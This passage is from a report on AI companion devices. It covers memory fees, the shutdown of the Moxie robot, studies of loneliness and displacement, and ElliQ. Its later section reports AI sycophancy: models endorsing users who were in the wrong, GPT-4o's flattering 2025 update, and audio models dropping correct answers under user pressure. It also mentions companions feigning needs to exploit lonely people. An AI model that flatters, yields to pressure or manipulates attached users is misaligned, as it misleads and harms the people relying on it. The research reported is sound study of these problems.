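Friend remembers only the last 30 days unless its owner pays a fee, which adds up to the price of the pendant after about 25 months. Engadget suggests that a friend who forgets its owner every 30 days might be worse than the fee. The fee becomes harder to refuse over time, because someone who has worn the pendant for a year has more shared history to lose than a new owner.

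Forgetting has advantages, too. The mistaken note about Nadia's mother and the summary of her former colleague's diagnosis would both expire. A better design would let the owner choose which memories to keep, without charging her for them.

A companion can also change while its memory stays intact. Schiffmann told Roytburg that he had deliberately "lobotomized" Friend's personality after complaints. Replika users described their companions with the same word in February 2023, when the company removed erotic role-play. The app still worked, but many felt that their companions had become cold and unrecognisable.

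Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied posts about such endings in five Reddit communities for users of AI companions. They describe an "ambiguous loss", in which the companion is neither fully present nor fully gone. Users who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to fix it, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. Choosing to leave could still hurt, as it did for a married father who deleted a role-play app because he thought about it constantly, then wrote that he felt "empty". Posts like these come from people who cared enough to write, so they can't show how most users react.

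### The closure of Moxie

The best-documented loss of a physical companion involved Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten. Its maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing after a funding round collapsed, and that it expected the robots to stop working, probably within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Moxie needed a constant connection to an AI model in the cloud, so even an undamaged robot could no longer hold a conversation once the company stopped paying for the service.

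AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children* reports that refunds and repairs ended when Embodied, the robot's maker, closed, while customers on payment plans still owed money. Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain the closure to their children. In Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*, families describe or film what might be their last conversations with the robot.

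Embodied also introduced OpenMoxie, a way to run basic functions on a computer at home. But *I don't Want You to Die* (2025), a study of who should be responsible for such closures, notes that maintaining OpenMoxie takes significant programming skill. Many families probably couldn't use it. The study surveyed American adults who watched videos of children's reactions, so it is better evidence of what the public thinks companies owe families than of how the children coped.

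### How online communities react to disruptions

*Disrupted Companionship*, by Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), is the broadest comparison so far. They identified 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company altered or withdrew an AI companion, including shutdowns, new models, safety restrictions and limits on use. For 19 of these events, they analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after.

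Automatic classifiers flagged posts whose language suggested anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. A statistical model projected each community's earlier trend forward, then estimated how far the share of flagged posts jumped at the disruption and how the trend changed afterwards. The analysis also included three communities about films, mental health and Alexa to allow for outside events.

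The table shows changes in odds. For example, if 2% of posts suggested suicidal thoughts before an event, an 11.5% increase in the odds would raise that to about 2.2%. A dash means the effect did not pass the researchers' check for statistical error.

| Type of language | Immediate change for an average event | Difference when the event cut off part of the relationship | Difference when the company gave no practical help |
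|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | – | – |
| Stress | +5.8% | +12.3% | – |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | +45.6% | – |
| Loneliness | – | +35.2% | +49.2% |
| Depression | – | +9.7% | +7.7% |

An event counted as cutting off part of the relationship if users lost something that had supported it, such as a particular model or kind of conversation. Practical help included exported chats, refunds and temporary access to an old model. The two right-hand columns compare events with and without each feature, so they can't be added to the average.

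The average increases are modest, and the comparisons are imprecise. The plausible range for suicidal language after an average event is from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. For loneliness without practical help, it is a rise of 7% to 108%. That extra loneliness faded by about 3.8% a day, which would eliminate it in roughly ten days.

The average also probably looks worse than it should because, apart from events in which users lost access, the researchers included only disruptions with a documented backlash. The share of distressed posts can rise simply because upset users post more, even if nobody's mental health has changed. A classifier may also mistake talk of a companion's "death" for suicidal thoughts. The study is good evidence that disruptions upset these communities, but it can't show how many people were harmed.

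### What would make an ending easier?

A file of exported memories is probably the simplest remedy. When Inflection turned towards business customers, it let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations. Nadia could keep such a file as a diary or load it into another companion. But the new companion would have a different voice and way of talking, so it might not seem like the same character even with her history. The file would also contain what her friends had said near the pendant, which is a reason to let her remove other people's remarks before passing it on.

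Notice gives people time to say goodbye. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning before an AI interaction ended reduced feelings of loss, especially among more attached users. Their own study found no clear difference in immediate reactions between events with and without adequate notice. The trend in depressive language over the next two weeks was worse when notice was poor, but the estimate is uncertain. Even so, a notice period costs a financially healthy company little. A company that has run out of money, as Embodied had, may be unable to pay for its servers during the notice period unless it has set money aside in advance.

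Of these remedies, only offline operation could keep a companion talking after its maker closes, but it would have to work without the specialist skills that OpenMoxie requires. A model small enough to run at home might also give worse replies than the cloud model, so switching to it at the last minute could feel like another loss. Companies could avoid this by running the companion locally from the start, or by letting owners try the offline version before they buy.

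A companion could also have a planned ending. Some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left without dying, and Knox and colleagues suggest that such a happy departure might distress owners less. Poonsiriwong and colleagues sketch a cloud-shaped companion that encourages its user to practise relationships with other people and has a limited lifespan, which the user knows about from the start. These ideas need testing with users who are attached to their companions, some of whom may not want one that is designed to leave.

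## What companion studies show about loneliness and wellbeing

A companion with a planned ending makes most sense if its user would eventually be better off with people. Whether that is true depends on how companions affect users' loneliness during use, which researchers have studied mainly with text chatbots and much less with devices that speak.

Loneliness is the gap between the company people have and the company they want. Someone can live alone without feeling lonely, or feel lonely in a marriage, so a companion device could ease loneliness even if its user sees no more people than before.

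### Support and displacement

There are two main explanations of how AI companions affect loneliness. The support explanation is that talking to something attentive makes a person feel heard, which relieves loneliness. The displacement explanation is that users give the AI time and attention they would otherwise give to people, and end up more alone.

Both explanations are consistent with Nadia feeling better in the first hour after she tells her pendant about the failed interview. The relief may even cause the displacement, since lonely people normally look for company and she no longer feels the need to ring her brother. An experiment that ends after one conversation can therefore show that support works but can't rule out displacement.

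If companions provide support, users should start each conversation over the first month less lonely than they would otherwise have been. If companions displace human contact, users should make fewer calls and visits in that month, but they may not be lonelier yet, because most friendships survive a few quiet weeks. The predictions clearly conflict after a year. Users should be less lonely and see people as much as before if support is the stronger effect, but be lonelier and see people less if displacement is.

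How much a companion displaces human contact depends on more than hours of use. A companion that is always available and never needs anything could make friends seem like hard work. De Freitas suggests displacement can also happen when people direct their wish to look after someone towards an AI that appears to need them.

### The first hour and the first week

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that AI companions help with loneliness. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes in one of five ways and rated their loneliness before and after on a scale of 0 to 100. All the conversations were in text.

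| Activity for 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |

The AI and the human partner each reduced loneliness by about 7 points, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of several points between the two. The human partner was also a stranger doing paid online tasks, which is a low standard for human company. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 recruits because they failed a comprehension check, although the results held with them included.

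A larger experiment with 1,381 people tested why the AI helped. One group chatted with a caring companion, another with a formal assistant, and a third with a bot that only converted units, did sums and corrected grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and rose by 0.5 with the restricted bot. The companion's advantage was 0.38 standard deviations over the assistant and 0.50 over the restricted bot.

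People also felt far more heard by the companion, rating it 71 out of 100 compared with 25 for the assistant. Statistically, feeling heard explained more of the relief than how competent the chatbot seemed. This explanation is less certain, because people gave both ratings after the chat and a good mood could have raised both. But the random assignment does show that a caring manner relieves loneliness more than a formal one.

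In an earlier week-long experiment, the researchers had 314 people chat with an AI for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only answered the loneliness questions. This chatbot remembered earlier conversations and checked in if someone went quiet for two minutes, which made it a little like a companion device. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, a fall of 0.20 standard deviations.

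The relief didn't build up over time, however. Adding the reported gap of roughly 5 points to the chatbot users' after-chat score puts the comparison group's average at about 36, so before each chat, users were about as lonely as people who had no chatbot. In his later review, De Freitas describes the benefit as acute and not durable. It may still be worth having, since it could make an hour of each evening easier for someone who is regularly lonely then.

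### Compared with a classmate or a crossword

Chatbots appear less useful when the comparison group is also given an activity. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes a trial with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote a brief journal entry. The researchers had based Sam's supportive style on relationship science.

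Texting a fellow student reduced loneliness by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot, Sam, was no more effective than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand and that Sam may not have remembered earlier chats, both of which would have favoured the human partner. He also suggests that a fellow student offers a way into a wider social circle. Chatbots lack this advantage, but it is greatest at the start of university, when students are looking for friends. A housebound 80-year-old would have fewer chances to meet people this way.

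Feeling heard may also differ from feeling known. The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the "sense of being known by another person". If he is right, this could explain why the relief wears off between chats.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people either to text with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Of these, 155 finished. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which was measured by a questionnaire about belonging and satisfaction with relationships.

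With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It rules out a large benefit or harm from ten minutes a day, but not an effect as small as the one De Freitas and colleagues found after each chat. Ten minutes a day is also too little to displace much time with friends.

After one and two weeks, Replika users said they wanted company, support or someone to talk to more than the word-game players did (about 1.9 compared with 1.5 on a five-point scale), but the difference had gone by day 21. If the chatbot were displacing human contact by satisfying users' social needs, we would expect them to want these things less than the word-game players did. But the questions don't distinguish between being keen to see people and feeling the absence of company.

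Other studies have found benefits that lasted longer. De Freitas cites a study he co-wrote, a six-week trial of a companion app focused on wellbeing. Students who received the app became less lonely than students who didn't, and felt more connected to their university, which is the opposite of displacement. PsyPost reports another study in which a group using Replika was less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months. That study also involved extra attention from teachers, so it doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect.

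Much of the disagreement between these trials probably comes from differences in their comparison groups and in when they measured loneliness. Using a chatbot tends to reduce loneliness more than doing nothing, especially if researchers ask as soon as the chat ends. The advantage shrinks or disappears when they ask later and the comparison group has written in a journal, done a puzzle or talked with a classmate.

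### A year of use

No trial has randomly assigned people to a companion for a year, so the long-term evidence comes from surveys. The broadest, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), surveyed 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia every four months for 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of them completed all four surveys and that 26% to 30% were using chatbots socially at any one time. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

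People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated at the next survey. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that even small increases in use were linked to greater isolation.

However, Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted lower connection. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

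The researchers also asked about break-ups, house moves and other upheavals, which might have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use. A break-up tended to lower social connection, but people didn't use chatbots more after one. That makes upheavals a less likely explanation, though a slower change, such as worsening depression, could still produce the same pattern.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Americans who already used Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 had stopped using it. The study had no comparison group of people who had never used a companion.

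People who used the chatbot heavily at the start tended to keep doing so, and they came to use it more for company. This suggests that someone could buy a speaker for its timers and gradually come to rely on it as a friend.

At the second survey, more intensive users spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The researchers take this as support for displacement, but the amounts are small:

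1. Using the chatbot one standard deviation more intensively went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people.
2. One standard deviation less time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations lower wellbeing.
3. Multiplying the two gives a drop in wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations through lost human contact.

The study's figures don't support the abstract's claim that lower human contact "mainly" explained the link between companion use and wellbeing. The part of the link that human contact didn't explain was about 0.06 standard deviations, more than twice the part it did explain. The unexplained part wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show it was zero.

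A bigger problem is that the researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and wellbeing. Losing touch with friends during the year might have led someone both to use the chatbot and to feel worse. The first survey can't rule this out, since chatbot use at that point had no direct link with wellbeing a year later. The study also lost 63% of its participants, and the most intensive chatbot users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this, but the adjustment relies on their having measured the right factors.

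Displacement looks more plausible from these two surveys than from the three-week trial, but neither survey shows that a companion would make a typical user lonelier.

### When people choose the AI and when they don't

In most trials, researchers decide whether participants talk to an AI. Shi and colleagues ran two experiments to test how much this matters. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to share it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute text conversation. The analysis covered 944 people, about two-thirds of whom had chosen the AI.

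The AI did better than the human listeners only among people who had wanted it. Among those who chose the AI, people who got it rated their satisfaction 1.22 points higher, and their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher, than people who got a human. People who wanted a human but got the AI rated it much as others rated the human listeners, though they were slightly more satisfied. The AI's replies were equally empathetic whether people had wanted the AI or a human, according to an automated check, so people's preferences seem to have changed how they received similar replies.

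Talking to the AI also made people more likely to say they would choose an AI for a future emotional experience; 70.1% said this, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues warn that contact with AI could gradually draw people away from human support.

Most of that gap, however, came from people who had talked to a human. In the study's own counts, 68% of the people assigned to the AI and 62% of those assigned to a person had chosen an AI at the start. Five minutes with the AI therefore raised the share choosing an AI by about 2 percentage points, while five minutes with a stranger lowered it by about 17. These changes are approximate because the two questions were worded slightly differently. If talking with friends has a similar effect, helping a lonely person have one good conversation with another person may matter more than keeping them away from AI.

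The researchers also reanalysed the 28-day ChatGPT trial, in which some of the 981 participants typed and others spoke. They looked at whether people would choose to talk to an AI, a human or both about personal issues.

| Assigned conversation topic | Would choose AI, start to end | Would choose a human, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
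| Impersonal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

Personal conversations shifted people's preferences, even though the researchers had chosen the topics. People assigned impersonal topics barely changed, so daily use alone didn't cause the shift. This is a concern for companion devices, which are designed for personal conversation.

The shift is in stated preference, not behaviour, and nearly three-quarters of the personal group would still choose a human. The personal and impersonal groups also differed by 11 percentage points before the trial began. With about 327 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. One possible cause is dropout, if people who disliked discussing personal matters with an AI were more likely to leave the personal group. The reanalysis adjusted for starting preferences, but it couldn't recover the views of people who left.

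### Who does better and who does worse

People who feel very close to an AI can be less lonely than those who feel detached from it. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who used text-based AI socially and sorted them into five groups, from detached to deeply attached. The most attached group, 6.5% of the sample, averaged 2.63 for loneliness on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.05 for the most detached.

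The groups explained 34% of the variation in how far people felt the AI met their need for closeness, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The 34% figure is partly circular, because someone who feels close to an AI will also report that it provides closeness. The 4% figure suggests that people can be very satisfied with a companion and still be as lonely as anyone else.

People with few friends may be at more risk. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. As with the year-long surveys, we can't tell how much of this difference existed before they started using the app. But makers most want to help these people, so a trial should look at them separately.

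A companion can also both support a person and displace their other relationships. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which companions improved users' mental health but weakened their offline relationships. Both effects were stronger with augmented-reality features than with plain text. A voice might also strengthen both, though hearing a companion is different from seeing one.

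Guingrich and Graziano found that people who most wanted company were more likely to see Replika as human-like (a correlation of 0.40), while loneliness made almost no difference (0.03). Those who saw it as human-like also tended to report that it had helped their relationships with friends and family, and by day 21 this correlation was 0.71, which is very strong for this kind of research. Yet seeing Replika as human-like was not significantly linked to their scores on the social health questionnaire. People may sincerely believe that a companion has improved their social life even when a fuller questionnaire shows no improvement.

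### Why buyers differ from trial participants

People who buy a companion want one, talk to it when they feel the need and usually pick the subject, whereas a trial participant may be talking to one for ten minutes before bed because a researcher is paying them to. Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which protected their privacy but ruled out many of the conversations in which people most want to feel heard.

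Trials that assign people a chatbot may underestimate the relief it gives to those who want one. They may also underestimate the harm, because few participants will let an assigned chatbot replace their friends. Surveys of existing users often miss people who stopped using the companion because they found it useless, and may also miss some of those it harmed.

Hwang and colleagues found that participants came to see an assigned generic chatbot as more like their own companion, which is somewhat reassuring about assigned chatbots. But all the participants already had a companion, so we can learn little from this result about people who never wanted one.

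A waiting-list trial would deal with most of these problems. Researchers could recruit people who had already decided to buy a pendant, then give half of them one immediately and the rest one six months later. During those six months, both groups would want the device but only one would have it. They could also count calls and visits from the start instead of asking about them at the end.

### Smart speakers and ElliQ

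Companies and public agencies have tried out physical companion devices mainly with older people, many of whom live alone. Speech suits people who find a touchscreen hard to see or use.

Smart speaker studies have mostly been small. In *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults* (2021), Jones, Hanus and colleagues gave Amazon Echo speakers to people aged 75 and over who lived alone. Loneliness was lower after four weeks, but the study had no comparison group without a speaker.

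That is a serious weakness, as the week-long chatbot experiment shows. People who only answered questions became less lonely by about 1.4 points a day, or roughly 8.5 points from the first day to the last. This was more than the relief from a typical chat. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily questions may have felt like someone checking in. A researcher who visits an older person, sets up a speaker and returns to ask how things are going provides far more attention than an online questionnaire.

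In the study of Echo Dots in older people's homes, which counted how often the speaker misheard, each speaker handled about six interactions a day. Many of those were probably commands, so an ordinary speaker may provide very little conversation.

ElliQ, the lamp-like robot from Intuition Robotics, is a better test because it starts conversations itself. New York State's Office for the Aging has given it to hundreds of older residents. In 2023 the agency announced a 95% reduction in loneliness among users, and said they interacted with ElliQ more than 30 times a day.

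The 95% figure is more likely to be the share of surveyed users who felt that ElliQ had made them less lonely than a 95% fall in anyone's loneliness score. Either way, the announcement didn't compare these users with similar people who had no robot. A survey of users would also leave out residents who refused ElliQ or sent it back. The public agency doesn't sell ElliQ, but it does have an interest in showing that the purchase was justified.

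The Replika trial gives another reason for caution, since participants reported social benefits that the social health questionnaire didn't detect. The New York figures are good evidence that many older people like ElliQ and use it often, which is useful to know because many devices for older people go unused. But we can't tell from them how much loneliness the robot relieves.

De Freitas and colleagues note that reviews combining many studies have found no significant reduction in loneliness from robot pets, although some individual studies with older people have been more promising. Robot pets can't hold a conversation, so these results don't apply directly to a device that talks.

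A fair trial would compare ElliQ with an alternative that a public agency could afford, such as phone calls. De Freitas and colleagues describe a four-week programme in which trained callers rang people two to five times a week for about ten minutes, and loneliness fell. Phone calls also need no screen, so the comparison would come close to isolating what a human caller adds. If the robot did nearly as well, its constant availability might make it the better choice for some people, but if it did much worse, the money might be better spent on callers.

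### Consent and deception in dementia

A person with dementia may benefit more than most from a companion that answers the same question ten times in the same patient tone. But they may not remember that they agreed to the device or that it is listening. The buyer is often a son or daughter, whose consent doesn't show that the parent wants the companion in the room.

Families can ask for consent early, while the person still understands what the device does, and write down the answer. But someone who liked the idea two years ago may now find the voice frightening, so carers would also need to watch how the person reacts and remove the device if it causes distress, even if everyone signed the form.

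Deception is hard to avoid because an owner may come to believe her companion is a neighbour, even if it introduces itself as a machine every morning. Correcting her each time could upset her, and many carers already let harmless mistakes pass. It would be much worse if the maker encouraged the mistake, for example by giving the device her dead husband's voice.

The 15-minute experiment suggests that a companion doesn't need to pass for a person to be comforting. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 9.9 among those who thought it was a person. The second group had only 32 people and was lonelier at the start, so the extra relief may not be real. The participants were online workers with an average age of 41, so the results may not apply to people with dementia.

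De Freitas is also concerned about older people who have lost family members or pets and have few others to care for. A device that says it is lonely could exploit their wish to look after someone. People with dementia may also be less able to recognise this as a sales tactic, or to understand why the companion has gone silent if its maker closes. A companion for this group should never claim to have needs.

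### What no study has reproduced

None of these studies tested the effect on loneliness of the following conditions, all of which can apply to an always-on companion, against a group without the device:

- **Continuous capture.** Participants opened an app or addressed a speaker. They didn't wear a microphone that processed their conversations with other people.
- **Memory of overheard speech.** The week-long chatbot remembered only what its users had typed to it, whereas a pendant can bring up something a friend said at lunch.
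- **Unprompted speech throughout the day.** That chatbot checked in during a session that had already started. ElliQ does begin conversations, but the New York figures have no comparison group.
- **Hours of spoken contact.** The controlled trials asked for between 5 and 15 minutes a day, mostly in text.
- **Effects on friends and family.** Researchers asked users about their relationships, but not whether friends confided less or visited less often because a device was listening.
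- **Ownership for longer than a year.** By then an owner may have paid for months of memory, lived through a change of personality and lost touch with people who might have helped when the service ended.

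## Agreement, flattery and persuasion by a companion

Suppose Nadia quarrels with her brother and asks her AI pendant whether she was unfair. If it says no, she becomes surer of something she already half believed. This could be sycophancy, where an AI agrees too readily. If it convinces her that she should give up her new job and move home, she ends up with a view she didn't hold before, which is persuasion.

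Persuasion and sycophancy are easy to confuse in a study. Persuasion moves people towards the AI's position, which changes their average opinion. Sycophancy strengthens the opinion each person already holds, so a survey could find no change in the average even if everyone had become more stubborn.

### How training on approval produces flattery

A language model first learns to predict text, and its maker then adjusts it using people's judgements. In a common method, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices and scores each reply, and the maker trains the language model to write replies that score highly. If people pick the more flattering of two equally accurate replies 55 times out of 100, the scoring model learns to rate flattery slightly higher. Training favours whatever scores higher, so a slight preference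 among raters can become a strong tendency in the language model, even if nobody intended it.

Research by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, concluded that sycophancy was "likely driven in part by human preference judgments" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later described its newest models as "the least sycophantic of any to date" (Associated Press, 2026), but this is a company's claim about its own products and doesn't mean the problem has gone.

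The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and endorsing harmful decisions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Companions rely on memory of earlier conversations much more than ChatGPT did then, and OpenAI said such memory could make the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

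Companions add another incentive because their makers can train them for engagement as well as approval. Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce, a companion chatbot whose makers explicitly optimised it for engagement. A pendant has no thumbs-up button, so its maker might treat a longer conversation as a sign of a good reply. Friend is also designed to validate its users.

Ratings of written replies may not apply to spoken ones. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that people judged identical replies differently when they heard them than when they read them. The difference varied from prompt to prompt, and listeners cared less about length than readers did. A company therefore can't assume that a model trained on text ratings will give good spoken advice, though the finding doesn't show that listeners reward flattery more than readers do.

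### What flattering advice does after a quarrel

The most thorough study of these effects, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026), began by measuring how often 11 models sided with their users. On 3,027 general requests for advice, humans endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, which appears to mean percentage points and would put them at about 87%.

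The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post they chose, the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In one post described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors should take their litter home, whereas GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

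Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such replies. In the first two, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a single reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn text chat with an AI that did one or the other. The table compares people who got flattering replies with those who got critical ones.

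| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" (1–7) | Willingness to make amends (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but one short chat still made them noticeably surer of themselves. Flattery also made participants less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half did so after flattering advice, compared with three-quarters after criticism. One reason may be that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

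Participants nonetheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. A company that trains its model on such ratings would therefore tend to reinforce flattery.

The researchers acknowledge that some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic, because every AI in the experiments either approved or disapproved. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study also measured intentions immediately afterwards, so we don't know how many people later made up or how long the effect lasted.

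The first experiment also varied the warmth of written replies separately from the advice they gave. A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that a companion's pleasant voice may do less harm than its advice, though the experiment did not test speech. However, training a companion to sound warm could also make it more agreeable, because the people rating its replies may not distinguish kindness from agreement.

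### Do models give in more easily to speech?

Cheng and colleagues tested only text. Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing is Believing?*, built a test called SYAUDIO for models that process sound directly. It has 4,319 multiple-choice questions in four sets: basic perception of sounds, speech and music; harder reasoning about recordings; spoken arithmetic; and spoken moral scenarios. Each of five models answered every question once. The researchers then put the model under four kinds of pressure:

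- **Negative feedback**, in mild, medium and strong versions, told the model that its answer was doubtful or wrong.
- **"Are you sure?"** questioned its confidence without naming another answer.
- **A suggested answer** told it, for example, "It should be B".
- **A planted premise** built another answer into the question, as though someone had already established it. The researchers call the model's acceptance of this premise mimicry.

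None of these gave the model new evidence. The first score, misleading susceptibility, is the share of initially correct answers that the model changed under pressure. The second, correction receptiveness, is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrected. A good model needs a low first score and a high second one, since a model that never changed its answers would score zero on both.

The table averages the results across the four sets of questions. The first four columns show correct answers that the model abandoned, and the last shows wrong answers that it corrected when the user suggested the right one. The questions were spoken, but the user's pressure was written.

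| Model | Strong negative feedback | "Are you sure?" | Wrong answer suggested | Wrong premise planted | Fixed after a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 41% | 34% | 56% | 59% | 20% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 11% | 9% | 18% | 54% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8% | 8% | 11% | 30% | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 14% | 12% | 12% | 26% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 9% | 6% | 24% | 11% |

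The planted premise misled every model more than any other tactic did. People often build premises into their questions in ordinary conversation, for example by asking "Why was he so rude to me?" instead of "Was he rude?" Audio-Flamingo-3 resisted most direct pressure, but it also ignored nearly all the correct suggestions, so its resistance came more from ignoring suggestions in general than from accuracy.

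GPT-4o mini and Gemini changed no more than about 2% of their correct arithmetic answers under any kind of pressure, but a planted premise changed about half of their correct answers to basic questions about sounds. A model can check a sum by redoing it, but it may have no comparable way to check what it heard. This is a problem when a pendant's owner disputes what somebody said.

Yao and colleagues also compared speech with text, using the arithmetic and moral questions and three models or model families. When both the question and the pressure were in text, the models abandoned an average of 14% of their correct answers. The figure rose to between 18% and 19% when only one was spoken, and to 42% when both were. The rise was large for all three, although Qwen2-Audio, at 80%, raised the average.

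Not all of that is flattery. The score counts any change from a correct answer, even to a wrong answer the user didn't suggest, so a model that had lost track of the spoken question would also look sycophantic. The researchers think flattery and losing track of the question may both play a part. In the main tests with a suggested answer or planted premise, they found that most changes did follow the user.

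Speaking speed made little difference. When a synthetic voice applied the pressure at half speed, models tended to keep correct answers slightly more often and to accept more corrections. At one and a half times normal speed, they tended to do the opposite, with many exceptions. Someone who talks quickly because she is upset might get slightly more agreement, but the researchers changed only the voice's speed, not its emotion. Background café chatter and birdsong had no consistent effect.

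The five models are older than those in today's best voice products, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from talking with someone about their brother. Extra training on 5,000 examples made the three open models less easily misled, so companies can reduce the problem if they test for it.

### A quarrel described and a quarrel overheard

Suppose Nadia types to a chatbot, "I told my brother about the interview and he changed the subject, so I hung up. Was I unfair?" She doesn't mention that he had first asked her twice how she was, or that he changed the subject to tell her his son was ill. The chatbot has only her version, but it could ask what he said next. A sycophantic chatbot would instead tell her that she deserved better.

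A pendant has more information, because it picked up her half of the call, including "You always make it about you" and the sound of her hanging up a few seconds later. If the quarrel had happened in her kitchen, it would have picked up his half too. In principle, it could then say, as a friend in the room might, "He told you his son was ill just before you got angry. Did you take that in?"

However, missing information can't be the whole cause of sycophancy. In the Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues studied, people concluded that the writer was wrong even from the writer's own one-sided account, but models given the same text took the writer's side half the time. The models in SYAUDIO had the recording and still gave up correct answers when a user objected. A pendant that had heard the whole quarrel might also give up a correct judgement when Nadia insisted that her brother had been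 rude.

Overhearing could also make bad advice more convincing. In the experiment that labelled replies as human or AI, flattery had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. "I heard the whole thing, and you were very patient" sounds like a witness's account, which a chatbot that has read only Nadia's message couldn't give. But the device may have misheard, or may be working from a summary that describes her brother as unsupportive because she complained about him last month.

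No study has compared these situations directly. Researchers could stage quarrels and give the same model a typed account, half the recording or all of it, then compare its verdicts with those of people who heard the whole recording. Until then, it seems safer to assume that more context helps only if the maker has also trained the model to disagree.

### False beliefs and delusions

Agreement is most dangerous when a user holds a false belief that is already cutting them off from other people. Cheng and colleagues note that high-profile incidents have linked sycophantic AI to delusions, self-harm and suicide. These incidents can't show how common such cases are, or whether the AI started a delusion, made it worse or was only in use while someone became ill.

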